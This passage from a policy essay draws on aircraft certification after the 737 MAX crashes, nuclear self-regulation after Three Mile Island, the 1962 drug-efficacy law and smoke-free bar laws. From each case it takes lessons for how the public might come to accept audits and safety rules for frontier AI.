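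Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. If it had, the rules were inadequate, because two of the aircraft crashed within five months. An AI developer could likewise follow its own published safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model.

Foreign regulators' reactions are the clearest evidence that the FAA lost credibility. They had usually relied on the FAA's judgment, but China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did, and the European agency insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

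In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but struck out the "delegate fully" language and required extensive changes to the programme. The FAA itself must now approve the company employees who certify designs on its behalf, and must appoint safety advisers to oversee and communicate with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Manufacturers must also adopt formal systems for managing safety risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

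It is too early to tell whether the reform made aircraft safer, because fatal airliner crashes are so rare that a few years without one prove little. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a factory error rather than a design flaw, so it doesn't directly test the new certification rules, but it did not help Boeing or the FAA regain trust.

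Airline safety improved greatly over the same decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff, so the MAX crashes don't prove that delegation is always a mistake. Delegation seems to fail when the company has information that the regulator lacks and a commercial reason to withhold it. The House report found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the MAX from the FAA, its customers and pilots. AI regulators would face the same problem if they relied on tests run by developers' employees. Outside auditors would help only if they had access to the same information as those employees.

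### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the country. A presidential commission rejected many utilities' assumption that a plant was safe if it met the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and told the industry to set higher standards and police them. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

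The institute sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all, which gave each a reason to care how the others behaved.

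Peer pressure had limits. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did little. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism helped force out the utility's top executives only after the shutdown. Rees concluded that the industry's self-regulation depended on the federal regulator behind it.

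Plants did become more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Average output rose from under 60 percent of capacity to about 90 percent by the early 2000s. The institute was not the only cause, because the NRC had tightened its own rules after the accident, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and mergers had also made reactors run more efficiently. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, damage that neither the institute nor the NRC had noticed in time.

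Public support, by contrast, fell and then recovered. Gallup found that 62 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44 percent in 2016 and 61 percent in 2025. The safety of American reactors did not fall and rise sharply over those years. Gallup linked the decline in support to cheap fuel, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. The plants' grades are also secret, so they can't reassure the public, although secrecy may have made plant managers franker with their inspectors.

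The White House accord resembles the institute, since its signatories plan to write joint standards. But the utilities of 1979 were mostly local monopolies that lost nothing by teaching one another to run reactors safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and may not want a rival's engineers inside their laboratories. The NRC can also close a plant, while no federal regulator with comparable power backs the accord.

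### Proof that medicines work

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine was safe, but not that it worked. After holding hearings on drug prices, Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to require proof of both. The American Medical Association objected that doctors, not officials, should judge whether a drug was effective, and by early 1962 the bill was in trouble.

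That July the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence of its safety. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in Europe and elsewhere. Within three months, Congress unanimously passed a revised version of Kefauver's bill. Companies now needed evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and the FDA had to explicitly approve the drug.

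The new requirement to prove that drugs work was poorly matched to the disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had stopped it with powers the FDA already had. Public alarm provided the votes for a reform that its sponsors had wanted for other reasons. An AI disaster could similarly lead legislators to pass whichever bill was ready, whether or not it would have prevented the harm.

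The efficacy rule did expose a real problem. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for those drugs, and perhaps going without better ones.

The 1962 drug law delayed new medicines. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little use. Better evidence on the effects of delay comes from a 1992 law under which companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety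 reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's new deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later.

Critics are therefore right that delay causes deaths, but this is mainly an argument for more reviewers. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority over drug companies rests largely on its reputation for protecting the public. Approving another drug as harmful as thalidomide would destroy that reputation, whereas people who die waiting for a drug rarely know that an earlier approval would have saved them. AIDS activists drew attention to the harm from delay in the late 1980s by protesting outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency widened access to experimental drugs.

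A regulator that delayed AI models would face similar pressure to be cautious, and developers would be right to ask it to count the benefits lost to the delay. They would have more trouble proving the size of that loss than drug companies do, because a drug trial estimates how many patients a medicine saves, but no comparable trial measures what society loses when a general-purpose model is released a month late.

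### Smoke-free bars

Unlike the rules in the other cases, smoke-free laws did not follow a disaster. Evidence that second-hand smoke causes disease had built up over decades. Bar owners fought the laws hard, predicting that smokers would stay at home and pubs would close. California banned smoking in bars in 1998, and in March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban it in all enclosed workplaces, including pubs.

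Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) interviewed Irish smokers shortly before Ireland's smoke-free law took effect and again eight or nine months afterwards. They also interviewed smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet. Before the law, 98 percent of the Irish smokers reported that people had been smoking in the pub they last visited, compared with 5 percent afterwards. Support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13 percent to 46 percent among Irish smokers, and by much less among British smokers. This suggests that living with the law changed people's minds, although some smokers may have hesitated to criticize a popular law to an interviewer.

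Most Irish smokers still didn't support a total smoking ban in pubs, but hardly anyone was smoking in them, so many smokers must have been obeying a rule they disliked. They may have thought the rule legitimate, feared the fine or wanted to avoid an argument with the landlord. The survey can't distinguish between these motives.

Compliance with the smoke-free law came more slowly in California. In Los Angeles County, the share of free-standing bars where patrons complied rose from 46 percent in 1998 to 76 percent in 2002 (Weber and colleagues, 2003). Approval of the law among California's bar patrons rose from 60 percent to 73 percent in its first two and a half years (Tang and colleagues, 2003).

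Smoke-free rules did not, on average, cause the collapse in trade that restaurant and bar owners had predicted. Michelle Scollo and colleagues (2003) reviewed 97 studies of the rules' effects on these businesses. The best-designed studies found no loss or a small gain, and the tobacco industry had supported most of the studies that found a loss. However, Scott Adams and Chad Cotti (2007) found that employment in American bars fell after local bans, though employment in restaurants did not.

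Adams and Cotti found that fatal crashes involving alcohol rose after local bans on smoking in bars, apparently because some smokers drove further to reach a bar where they could still smoke. A national law like Ireland's leaves almost no such bars to drive to. The finding supports AI developers who say they would more readily accept a rule that also bound their rivals, including those in other states.

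Acceptance of AI audits probably won't grow the same way. Everyone who entered an Irish pub in April 2004, smokers included, could smell the difference. Customers also helped enforce the ban, since anyone could see a lit cigarette. A successful audit of an AI model produces nothing the public would notice, so most people would learn about the audit system only when it failed.

### Comparing the five cases

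| Case | Visible disaster | Independence of inspectors | Even application | Cost to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Enron and WorldCom | A public board inspects auditors, but companies still pay them | The smallest and newest companies are exempt from 404(b) | High relative to revenue |
| Aviation | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Low for the MAX, since Boeing's employees did much of the checking | Companies with delegated powers checked their own work | Hard to judge, since few companies build airliners |
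| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island, with little radiation released | Industry inspectors, with a federal regulator behind them | Every operator joined | Hard to judge, since most operators were large |
| Medicines | Thalidomide, mostly abroad | Government reviewers, though companies run the trials | All new drugs | High, because trials are expensive |
| Smoke-free bars | None | Public officials, helped by customers | National in Ireland, local in parts of America | Small on average, but some bars lost trade |

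Five cases are too few to show which of the four features made people accept a rule, but some comparisons are still informative. People accepted smoke-free laws without a disaster, so one isn't necessary. Auditing shows that consent won after a disaster can fade. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed almost unanimously, but within ten years Congress had twice exempted companies from part of it, and in 2025 the House voted to abolish the audit inspector it created. Companies pay for audits every year, while fewer people remember Enron. Frontier AI has had alarming incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but nothing comparable to the MAX crashes. If legislators pass a safety law after a catastrophe, they should expect near-unanimous support to be temporary and should settle the inspector's funding and independence while it lasts.

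Small firms' complaints influenced lawmakers when a rule had high fixed costs and exempting those firms seemed to endanger few people. Congress could exempt small listed companies from an extra audit, but exempting small drug companies from proving that their medicines work would leave patients facing the same risk as before the rule. AI laws that exempt developers with low revenue treat their models as low-risk, more like small companies' accounts than their medicines. This is reasonable for most start-ups but wrong for a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

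These cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous and people write histories of rules that lasted. Suppose 100 new rules take effect, and acceptance then grows for 50 of them and shrinks for the other 50. If legislators later repeal 5 of the first group and 40 of the second, 55 rules survive, and acceptance will have grown for 45 of those (82 percent). A historian who studied only the surviving rules would conclude that opposition usually fades, although it faded for only half of the original 100.

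Rules that failed are easy to find. American regulators required most new cars of the 1974 model year to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The rule applied to every manufacturer and would probably have saved lives, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned such requirements before the end of 1974. Disasters don't always produce rules. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Congress made credit freezes free the next year, but it did not set a general standard for how companies must protect such data.
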